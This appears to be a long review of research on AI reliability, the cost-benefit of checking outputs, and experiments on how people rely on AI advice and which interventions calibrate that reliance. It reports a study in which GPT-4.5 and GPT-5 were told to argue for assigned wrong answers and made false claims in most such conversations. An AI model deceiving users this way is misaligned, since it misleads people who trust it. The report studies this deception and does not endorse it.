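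*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning and argues that high accuracy is not enough either. Durán discusses a program from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" faces, with an AUROC of 0.95. When its makers retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to about 48%, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photographs. But Durán argues that this does not justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because crime depends on laws and social conditions that the program left out.

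A system may also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its output matched the judgement of local doctors. (The doctors could have been wrong, but someone would have had to show that before relying on the system there.)

Rathkopf argues that a model can be unreliable by itself and still form part of a reliable procedure. A weather program called SEEDS typically generates 512 forecasts at a time, some of which may be physically impossible. This does little harm if the bad forecasts are rare and aren't all wrong in the same way. The developers also compare the resulting probabilities with past weather. This comparison helps only if future conditions resemble past ones in the ways that affect the forecasts, and judging that takes knowledge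 of the weather. Rathkopf therefore thinks such procedures work only in fields where the science is already mature. A chatbot that answers questions about anything will often be used outside such fields.

Computational reliabilism is therefore compatible with considerable humility. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving people "defeasible" reasons to act on an output, which new evidence can overturn. Discovering a blind spot overturns those reasons in the cases the blind spot affects. The position rules out only the demand that people understand a system before they rely on it at all.

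### Are human experts any better?

Relying too little on an AI system can do as much harm as relying on it too much. Human experts have blind spots too, so the fair comparison is between the system and whatever people would use instead. Suppose a system misses 5% of urgent cases and the nurse who would otherwise take the calls misses 8%. Rejecting the system for fear of unknown faults would mean missing three more of every hundred urgent cases, unless those faults were large enough to close the gap.

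However, it is often unclear which side is better. Hatherley (2025) notes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that the answer can differ between the whole population, a local community and patients with one disease. A system might beat the nurse overall and still do worse on asthma. He adds that claims of machine superiority have usually proved exaggerated or misleading under closer scrutiny.

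Hatherley is concerned with updates that change a system's answers for reasons users can't understand. He also considers the objection that this holds AI to a double standard, since human experts change their advice without explaining why. He replies that experts can answer questions about their reasons, are less sensitive to small changes in what they know, and affect fewer decisions. The point about reasons is not decisive, because people can give convincing but mistaken accounts of their own thinking. The point about scale is stronger, because a single system used everywhere will miss the same cases everywhere. A thousand nurses will have different blind spots, so one may catch what another would miss. But the system's developer may be able to correct it everywhere at once.

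### Will better models solve the problem?

AI models improve quickly, so past failures may be a poor guide to present systems. Ludwig Fahrbach made a similar point about science in 2011. He estimated that the discarded theories cited in the pessimistic induction came from the first 5% of all scientific work, while most theories from the last 50 to 80 years have survived. Brad Wray replied that scientists in 1890 or 1950 could have said the same about their own recent theories, many of which were later discarded. But the quality of scientists' evidence has differed over time, so the argument could have been wrong in 1890 and still be right now. How far to trust a current AI model likewise depends on the evidence about that model.

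That evidence is mixed, since agents have gained much more in accuracy than in reliability. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. If each of these steps took two years, an agent at 90% would need eight years to reach 99.999%.

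Improving a system can also make users' experience with it out of date. Suppose a new version answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, up from 900, but gets 27 of the original 900 wrong. Users may have learned to accept those answers without checking. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the joint performance of people and AI until users learned how the new version behaved.

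### When is an output worth checking?

Doubt can still be useful when nobody knows exactly where to direct it, contrary to a more practical objection. A nurse who knows only that a system has some undiscovered fault can work out whether a whole class of outputs is worth checking, even though she can't tell which individual outputs to check.

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of errors that a check catches, and *c* the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the expected total cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking therefore pays when

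*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If *p* is 1%, *d* is 0.6, *L* is 5,000 and *c* is 20, a check prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × 5,000 = 30. This is more than the 20 it costs, so the output is worth checking. The break-even error rate is 20/(0.6 × 5,000), or about 0.67%.

The rule omits any harm done by the check. If the checker wrongly changes 0.3% of right outputs, and each such error loses the same 5,000, this adds an average loss of about 15 per output. The net benefit falls to 15, so the check is no longer worthwhile.

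The error rate is also uncertain. If the 1% came from 10 errors in 1,000 realistic tests, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.7% and a check could be worth up to 51, which would not change the decision. But after a clean test record, the decision can depend on whether it is based on the upper bound or an average estimate. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, like the one Littlewood and Strigini imagined, would expect a rate of about 1/*n* after *n* clean tests, which is a third of the upper bound.

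| Clean tests | Average estimate of *p* | Value of a check | Upper bound for *p* | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 30 | 3% | 90 |
| 300 | 0.33% | 10 | 1% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.3% | 9 |

A check still costs 20, so both figures make it worth buying after 100 clean tests, and neither does after 1,000. After 300, someone who wants the lowest average cost would skip the check, while someone guarding against a plausible bad case would pay for it as insurance. That insurance makes sense when a run of errors could ruin a patient's health or bankrupt a firm. Neither figure applies to kinds of cases that the tests left out, and a cautious user would assume a higher error rate for those.

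General doubt can therefore change which uses need checks, though it can't help anyone choose between two similar outputs. If doubt raises *p* from 1% to 2%, checking becomes worthwhile at a potential loss of about 1,700 instead of 3,300. An email draft that could cause a loss of 50 still isn't worth checking.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

If a system is right often enough, it may not matter that nobody can predict its errors. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle, but think that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. Even at 99.999% accuracy, an agent would make about ten errors in a million decisions.

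The checking rule shows roughly how many nines of accuracy a particular use needs. If *d* is still 0.6 and *c* is still 20, the required accuracy depends on the loss.

| Loss from one error | Error rate below which a check doesn't pay | Clean tests needed to bring the upper bound that low |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.7% | 45 |
| 5,000 | 0.67% | 450 |
| 50,000 | 0.067% | 4,500 |
| 500,000 | 0.0067% | 45,000 |
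| 5,000,000 | 0.00067% | 450,000 |

On these figures, three to five nines would be right for losses between about 33,000 and 3.3 million. A tool for drafting emails needs far less reliability, and five nines would not be enough for the last row. The higher levels are very hard to demonstrate by testing.

### Irreversible and large-scale uses

When the possible loss is very large, checking every output may not be enough. In the original example, the check misses 40% of errors, which leaves an average loss of 20 per output. If each error loses 500,000, the average rises to 2,000, and doubling *p* doubles it. Doubt about *p* then matters for deciding whether to use the system at all, or whether to limit what it can do.

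The damage from a mistake depends largely on whether someone can undo it. A company whose database is deleted may lose a few hours' work if it has a recent backup, and could go out of business if it doesn't. A backup helps even when nobody knows what might cause the deletion, which makes it especially useful against unknown failures.

Averages can hide this difference. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety by multiplying the chance that it breaks a rule by the average severity of the harm, and subtracting the result from 1. Minor harm counts as 0.25 and severe harm as 1, so an agent that does minor harm in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that does severe harm in 1%. Most people would much prefer the first agent if "severe" meant losing the company's records. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because good results elsewhere could hide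 a rare disaster.

Scale matters because a blind spot can repeat the same error many times. Suppose an undiscovered fault affects 0.1% of a million decisions and each error loses 5,000, for a total loss of 5 million. If a check costs 20 and catches 60% of errors, checking any one decision isn't worthwhile, since it would prevent an average loss of only 3. But checking a random 3,000 decisions before the rest go ahead would cost 60,000 and have an 83% chance of catching at least one error. If that led staff to find and fix the fault, it would prevent nearly all of the loss. Even if there were only a one-in-ten chance that such a fault existed, the expected saving would be over 400,000 before subtracting the cost of the checks. The same sample would be a poor investment against random errors, because catching one doesn't prevent the next.

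## How do people adjust their trust in an AI that is sometimes wrong?

People adjust their trust in an AI system fairly well when they soon learn whether each answer was right. Researchers call this ground-truth feedback. Without it, people may keep following a system that has been wrong every time. Chatbot users often get little of this feedback because they tend to ask about things they don't know.

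### Four experiments with good and bad advisors

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an advisor's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

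In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The third experiment left out the middle group. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people ended up choosing its answer.

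| Experiment | Feedback after each answer? | How sure people were before the last conversation | Followed an advisor that had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students | Yes | Very sure, and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: students | No | Very sure, and right | 38% | – | 48% |
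| 4: adults, GPT-5 as advisor | Yes | Very sure, right half the time | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: adults, another person as advisor | Yes | Very sure, right half the time | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people in the third experiment followed the reliable advisor 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers randomly assigned students to the feedback and no-feedback groups, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain the contrast. The third experiment also tested one-line hints in place of conversations. These persuaded far fewer people, but with feedback, people still followed reliable hints more often than unreliable ones (25% against 6%).

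In the first experiment, 61% of the students followed the advisor on the last question, even though it had just failed four times in a row and they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. This is a good example of reliance differing from trust. The result is less alarming given that the students had very little confidence in their own answers to that question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

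The advisor's last answer in the third experiment was always wrong, and the 67% of people with a reliable advisor who accepted it gave up a correct answer. Participants had been 95% sure of these correct answers on average. Trusting the advisor was still sensible. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a team's past products, four successes out of four give a probability of 5/6, or 83%, that the next answer will be right. Participants' own certainty was a much worse guide, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A system that is usually right will mislead careful users in the same way when it is wrong.

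People without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when they disagreed with the advisor, they switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting its false claims did not make them less likely to follow it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

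These experiments have several limits. The first three used students at one American university, and nobody earned anything for a right answer. All five conversations took place in one sitting, so the results may not apply to people who have used a chatbot for years. GPT-4.5 was also arguing for an assigned answer, and the language models in the study made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they had to defend a wrong one. A chatbot that is wrong by accident might concede more easily when a user objects. Participants received either immediate, authoritative feedback or none, while in ordinary life feedback often comes late or is hard to interpret. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice and doesn't get the job can't easily tell whether the advice was at fault.

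### Do people trust AI more than other people?

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice either from GPT-5 or from another participant, always with feedback. Across all five conversations, they ended up with the advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was GPT-5 and 65% when it was another participant.

Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in the AI, but GPT-5 may simply have argued better. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of advisor they had, although 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors'. The human advisors also had to defend assigned answers, often on subjects they knew little about. When arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One advisor, for example, claimed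 that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A doctor or a physics teacher might have done much better.

Older research found that people sometimes reject a computer program's advice even when it is accurate, a pattern that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015 as algorithm aversion. People also sometimes rely on such advice more than they should, which Logg and colleagues described in 2019 as algorithm appreciation. Ibrahim and colleagues list possible reasons for rejecting good advice, including past errors by the machine, overconfidence in one's own ability and a general discomfort with automation.

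The two findings may partly apply to different moments. Appreciation fits the start of the fourth experiment, when nobody had yet seen an advisor fail. In first conversations where the advisor disagreed with the participant, participants followed GPT-5 83% of the time and human advisors 50%. Aversion fits their behavior after errors became visible. By the last conversation, people followed GPT-5 35 percentage points less often if half its earlier advice had been wrong. For human advisors, the difference was 6 points and could have been chance.

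Even so, people followed GPT-5, which had been right half the time, about as often as they followed human advisors who had always been right. They penalised the AI more heavily for errors than they did humans, but they did not come to prefer the human advisors. If seeing errors triggers aversion to AI, that aversion should be more common among programmers, who can often see a failure, than among people who ask a chatbot about history or their health.

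### How readers judge an answer they can't check

Without feedback, a reader must judge an answer mostly by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, measured by its internal probabilities, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o on trivia. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

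Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their judgments had AUROC scores of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Readers responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", but they also became more confident when an explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra text did not help readers separate right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, there was no real difference between readers' AUROC with long explanations (0.54) and with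 only a statement of the model's confidence (0.57).

These models are old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. The models got only 50 to 63% of these questions right, so readers had unusually many chances to miss an error. The effect of length could well persist in newer models, since a longer answer can look more thorough whichever model wrote it.

Suspicion alone didn't help these readers much either. In the multiple-choice experiments, they could also choose their own answer after seeing the model's. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated their own expertise highly were no harder to persuade, though people who enjoy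 effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it can cause. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice despite having contrary information, and an omission error when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, a relative who assumes there is no emergency because no crisis banner appeared makes an omission error.

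Professional training reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating on the standard scale for breast images, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

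| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have missed the benefit of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by 37 points. However, the AI product was fictitious, so the experiment measured how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from AI. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also far too high for a useful product. Doctors might become suspicious of a system that failed so often, or be even less alert with one that failed once in a thousand scans.

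*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure automation bias in doctors who use ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult the chatbot. One group received correct suggestions, while the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The doctors who received flawed suggestions performed significantly worse, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups may understate the effect on those who read the wrong advice.

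Wrong advice can leave professionals worse off than no advice, as in the Boston Consulting Group experiment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved decisions, but incorrect support reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level. The paper also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

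Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. A program did little better than guessing when it used the doctors' notes to identify which patients had used PreA. The notes also showed no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, so the doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot's output. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how they would have responded to a convincing mistake.

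### Why rare failures teach users so little

Most of these experiments used advisors that failed far more often than a good chatbot does. Rare failures that come without warning are harder to learn from, because few users will notice enough of them.

Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in 200 wrong and a user asks it ten questions a week. Over a year, the user will ask 520 questions and receive two or three wrong answers on average. Only about 7% of such users will receive none. But if people recognise just one wrong answer in ten, 77% of them will not notice any errors all year.

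A blind spot makes this worse because it concentrates the errors on certain users. If every error concerns worsening asthma, people without asthma may never receive a wrong answer. They can then recommend the chatbot in good faith to a friend who has asthma.

Checking also comes to seem pointless when it rarely turns up a mistake, so people naturally do less of it. A user who checks 100 of this chatbot's answers, and never misses a mistake, has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong. In the long run, people may also lose the skill to check. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it. In their own survey, 18% of chatbot users said they had never experienced a hallucination and another 14% weren't sure. One of the unsure wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being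 affected".

It is less clear whether a good record increases trust. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained, because reliance on GPT-5, which was always right, rose only from 83% to 90%, a difference that could be chance. But their third experiment suggests that a good record can increase trust when people see it confirmed. Among people whose advisor had been right four times, those who received feedback followed the advisor's final, wrong answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who didn't. Either way, users have little reason to become more careful with a system that rarely makes visible errors.

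Users can't tell from one error how to adjust their trust. About half of the chatbot users in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. One participant, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether. People who ignore an error or abandon the tool don't use the most valuable information, which is the kind of case that went wrong. Some participants instead trusted the chatbot less when more was at stake.

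A user would need to recognise several errors of the same kind to identify a blind spot from experience. In the example above, a user notices one error in every 2,000 questions, or about one every four years. The developer would probably have replaced the model before the user noticed a second error.

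## Which interventions bring reliance closer to accuracy?

The most promising ways to bring reliance closer to accuracy are giving users sources they can check and telling them which cases a system gets wrong. Many other interventions make people follow an AI system more or less often, whether or not it is right. If a study reports only how often people accepted wrong advice, readers can't tell whether people became better at judging the advice or just more suspicious of all of it.

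### Measuring appropriate reliance

When a nurse agrees with an AI system, she may have followed its advice or reached the same answer by herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these possibilities by having people decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. They leave out cases where the first decision already matched the advice and calculate two rates:

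relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

A low score on the first rate means underreliance, and a low score on the second means overreliance.

An intervention can reduce overreliance and still make decisions worse. Suppose a nurse takes 1,000 calls, each with two options. She is right on 70% of them by herself, the system is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 560 calls, only the system on 240, only the nurse on 140, and neither on 60. The hospital then adds a warning that makes her more suspicious of the system.

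| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 80% (192 of 240) | 60% (144 of 240) |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% (56 of 140) | 60% (84 of 140) |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice | 84 | 56 |
| Right advice rejected | 48 | 96 |
| Total right decisions | 808 | 788 |

The warning cut overreliance by a third but led the nurse to make 20 fewer right decisions. She now gets fewer right than the 800 she would have got by following every recommendation.

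By some measures, this warning would be a success. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. In the example, this ratio improves from 0.8/0.6 (1.33) to 0.6/0.4 (1.5). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that little research has yet examined whether they are valid across fields.

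Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if a person with AI does better than either would alone. That requires the person to recognise some of the AI's errors. If the errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI.

### Expressing uncertainty

Developers can have a chatbot begin some answers by expressing doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose them so that half were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with doubt, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's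 not clear, but…"). All participants could search the internet.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Some answers with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Some answers with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

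(These are estimates from separate statistical models, so the overall figures are not exact averages of the other two.)

People's overall accuracy improved significantly when the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person. Impersonal doubt led to a smaller gain, which could have been due to chance. But people who saw no AI answers did at least as well, probably because about 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers without doubt. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system in future.

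The researchers placed the doubt at random, so it was as likely to precede a right answer as a wrong one. Within the first-person group, the doubt raised people's accuracy by about eight points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by three or four points when the AI was right. That is a net gain if half the answers are wrong. If the system were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would make about two fewer right decisions for every 100 answers with doubt added. The gains and losses would balance if the system were right about 70% of the time.

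Expressions of doubt are more useful when they appear mainly on wrong answers, so a good system needs a way to identify which of its answers are doubtful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, reports that Steyvers and colleagues found that matching the wording of explanations to a model's internal confidence brought readers' confidence closer to the model's accuracy.

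### Explanations and sources

Explanations may not help users spot mistakes, because a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and some of the same colleagues gave 308 people eight two-choice factual questions, along with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. They chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each participant saw some answers with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

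The last two columns show what these results would mean for systems that are right 50% and 90% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall, AI right 50% of the time | Overall, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
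| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers and possibly more likely to accept right ones. Sources alone gave the best results when the system was wrong half the time, but sources with an explanation would do best if the system were right 90% of the time. That projection assumes people would react the same way to a more accurate system, which they might not.

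Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Those who opened a source spent about twice as long on a question, and nearly two thirds of them still accepted the wrong answer.

The people who clicked may already have been more careful or suspicious. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence behind an AI system's advice tended to report relying on the system less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Links may therefore do little for someone who sees no reason to doubt an answer. In addition, Theta's sources were real and mostly accurate, but a chatbot may cite sources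 that don't exist.

A visible contradiction in an explanation may make people more likely to doubt a wrong answer. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted the answers with contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by accident on only three questions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the effect.

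Asking the chatbot to reconsider seemed to help less. In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people first used ChatGPT freely, then tried follow-up prompts such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence often rose. Across both parts of the study, people answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

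Explanations can still help people who reject too much good advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a program. For half of the participants, the program highlighted the words that had influenced its classification. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% and 69.5%). The program was normally right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on only half. People alone were right on about 55%, so at the program's normal accuracy they would have done much better by always following it.

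Later results also suggest that explanations mainly make people follow advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Some explanations make overreliance worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based ones, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

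### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Bo and colleagues compared three other interventions. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers varied the advice so that it was often wrong. One group saw this advice with no intervention. For the other groups, the researchers added a sentence telling users to verify the advice, highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability, or removed the final answer but kept the reasoning.

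On the LSAT questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' ratio of good to bad reliance. Highlighting and withheld answers made people more likely to resist wrong advice, but also seemed to make them reject right advice more often. On the jars, no intervention clearly improved appropriate reliance. People also took longer when the answer was withheld.

None of the interventions significantly changed final accuracy on either task. Across all groups, advice raised accuracy on the LSAT questions from 36.0% to 46.1%, but accuracy would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their first answer and the advice. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a bad choice about whether to follow the advice than after a good one.

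The disclaimer's success on two LSAT questions is weak evidence that it would keep working in a product people use every day. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a message they see all the time. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims it generated.

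General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. This is unsurprising, because a warning on every answer, like a stated confidence of 90% on every answer, doesn't help users choose which ones to check.

### Making people decide first

A more demanding approach is to make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such "cognitive forcing functions" in 2021 on decisions about nutrition, in which some of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and concluded that they could reduce overreliance. One way is to have users give their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they at least notice a disagreement.

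Requiring a first answer does not remove overreliance, however. Everyone in the experiments by Schemmer and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues had to decide first. In the hotel review experiment, people still gave up about three in ten of their right answers when the advice was wrong. The participants in the advisor experiments by Jones and colleagues had also answered beforehand, and many of them still accepted false claims. (Because all the groups in these experiments decided first, the results can't show how much worse people would have done otherwise.)

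Deciding first also uses up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. If a nurse needs two minutes to assess a call by herself and one minute with advice, requiring a first decision on 100 calls adds at least 100 minutes. If the hospital knows which kinds of call the system often gets wrong, requiring a first decision only for those would take less time.

### Telling users where a system fails

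A description of where a system fails gives users a reason to doubt some outputs without doubting them all. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong ran studies in three fields with 225 people. They told participants how well a model performed on particular groups of cases. These descriptions could significantly improve people's results by helping them both correct the AI's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate, a combination that general warnings usually fail to produce.

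Suppose a system is right on 10 of 20 calls about worsening asthma and on 76 of 80 other calls. A nurse who follows every recommendation gets 86 of the 100 calls right. If she knows about the weakness, decides the asthma calls herself and gets 17 of them right, her total rises to 93. Knowing about the weakness helps only because she is better than the system on asthma calls. If she would get only eight of them right, she should keep following the system's advice, even though it is wrong on half of those calls.

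Descriptions also go out of date. If an update raises the system's score on asthma calls to 19 out of 20, a nurse who still overrides it will make 93 right decisions instead of 95. Developers would therefore need to retest known weaknesses after each update and withdraw warnings that no longer apply.

A description of a system can include only the failures that someone has found. Suppose the system's four other errors all concern babies, and neither the developer nor the hospital has noticed. A warning about asthma won't help the nurse with calls about babies. It could even make her less careful with them, because she may assume that the short list of weaknesses is complete. A better description would also list the kinds of call the testers examined, so she could see that they never tested the system on these calls.

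It is also unclear how much attention people pay to a topic's risk when they haven't been told about a particular fault. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared risky and less risky topics within the same experiment. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants who used AI after a short introduction to writing prompts were still less accurate than those who worked without it. General training in a tool may therefore do little to help people recognise tasks it can't handle.

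### From experiments to ordinary use

Most of these experiments used short tasks and systems that were wrong about half the time. Such frequent errors make overreliance easier to study, but they also make a general increase in suspicion look more useful than it would be with a more accurate system. Blanchard and colleagues say there are few field studies of AI advisors that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. They also point out that most studies measure whether people followed an answer, but not whether they doubted it, tried to check it or succeeded.

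The right remedy depends on why someone doesn't check an answer. Someone who never doubts it needs a reason to, such as a specific warning, while someone who doubts it but has no time to investigate needs a quick way to check. A link to a source helps the second person more than the first. Quick feedback on which answers were right helps people adjust their trust, but ordinary users seldom get it.

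Even good interventions can't fix a conversation that went wrong before the model answered. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people assessed medical scenarios, either with an older language model or with their ordinary resources. The models identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. If a user leaves out an important symptom, for example, even a model that reasons well may give the wrong advice, and a perfectly calibrated warning about the model's errors won't supply the missing information.

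The evidence on each intervention is as follows.

| Intervention | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt | Reduced | No overall increase found, but may increase on right answers that carry the doubt | One large experiment with randomly placed doubt |
| Explanations | Unchanged or increased | Usually reduced | Several experiments, with effects that vary by type of explanation |
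| Sources | Reduced | Possibly reduced | One large experiment; most users didn't open the links |
| Visible contradictions | Probably reduced | Not tested | Weak: three questions, not assigned at random |
| General disclaimers | Mixed | Mixed | Conflicting results, with little evidence of lasting benefit |
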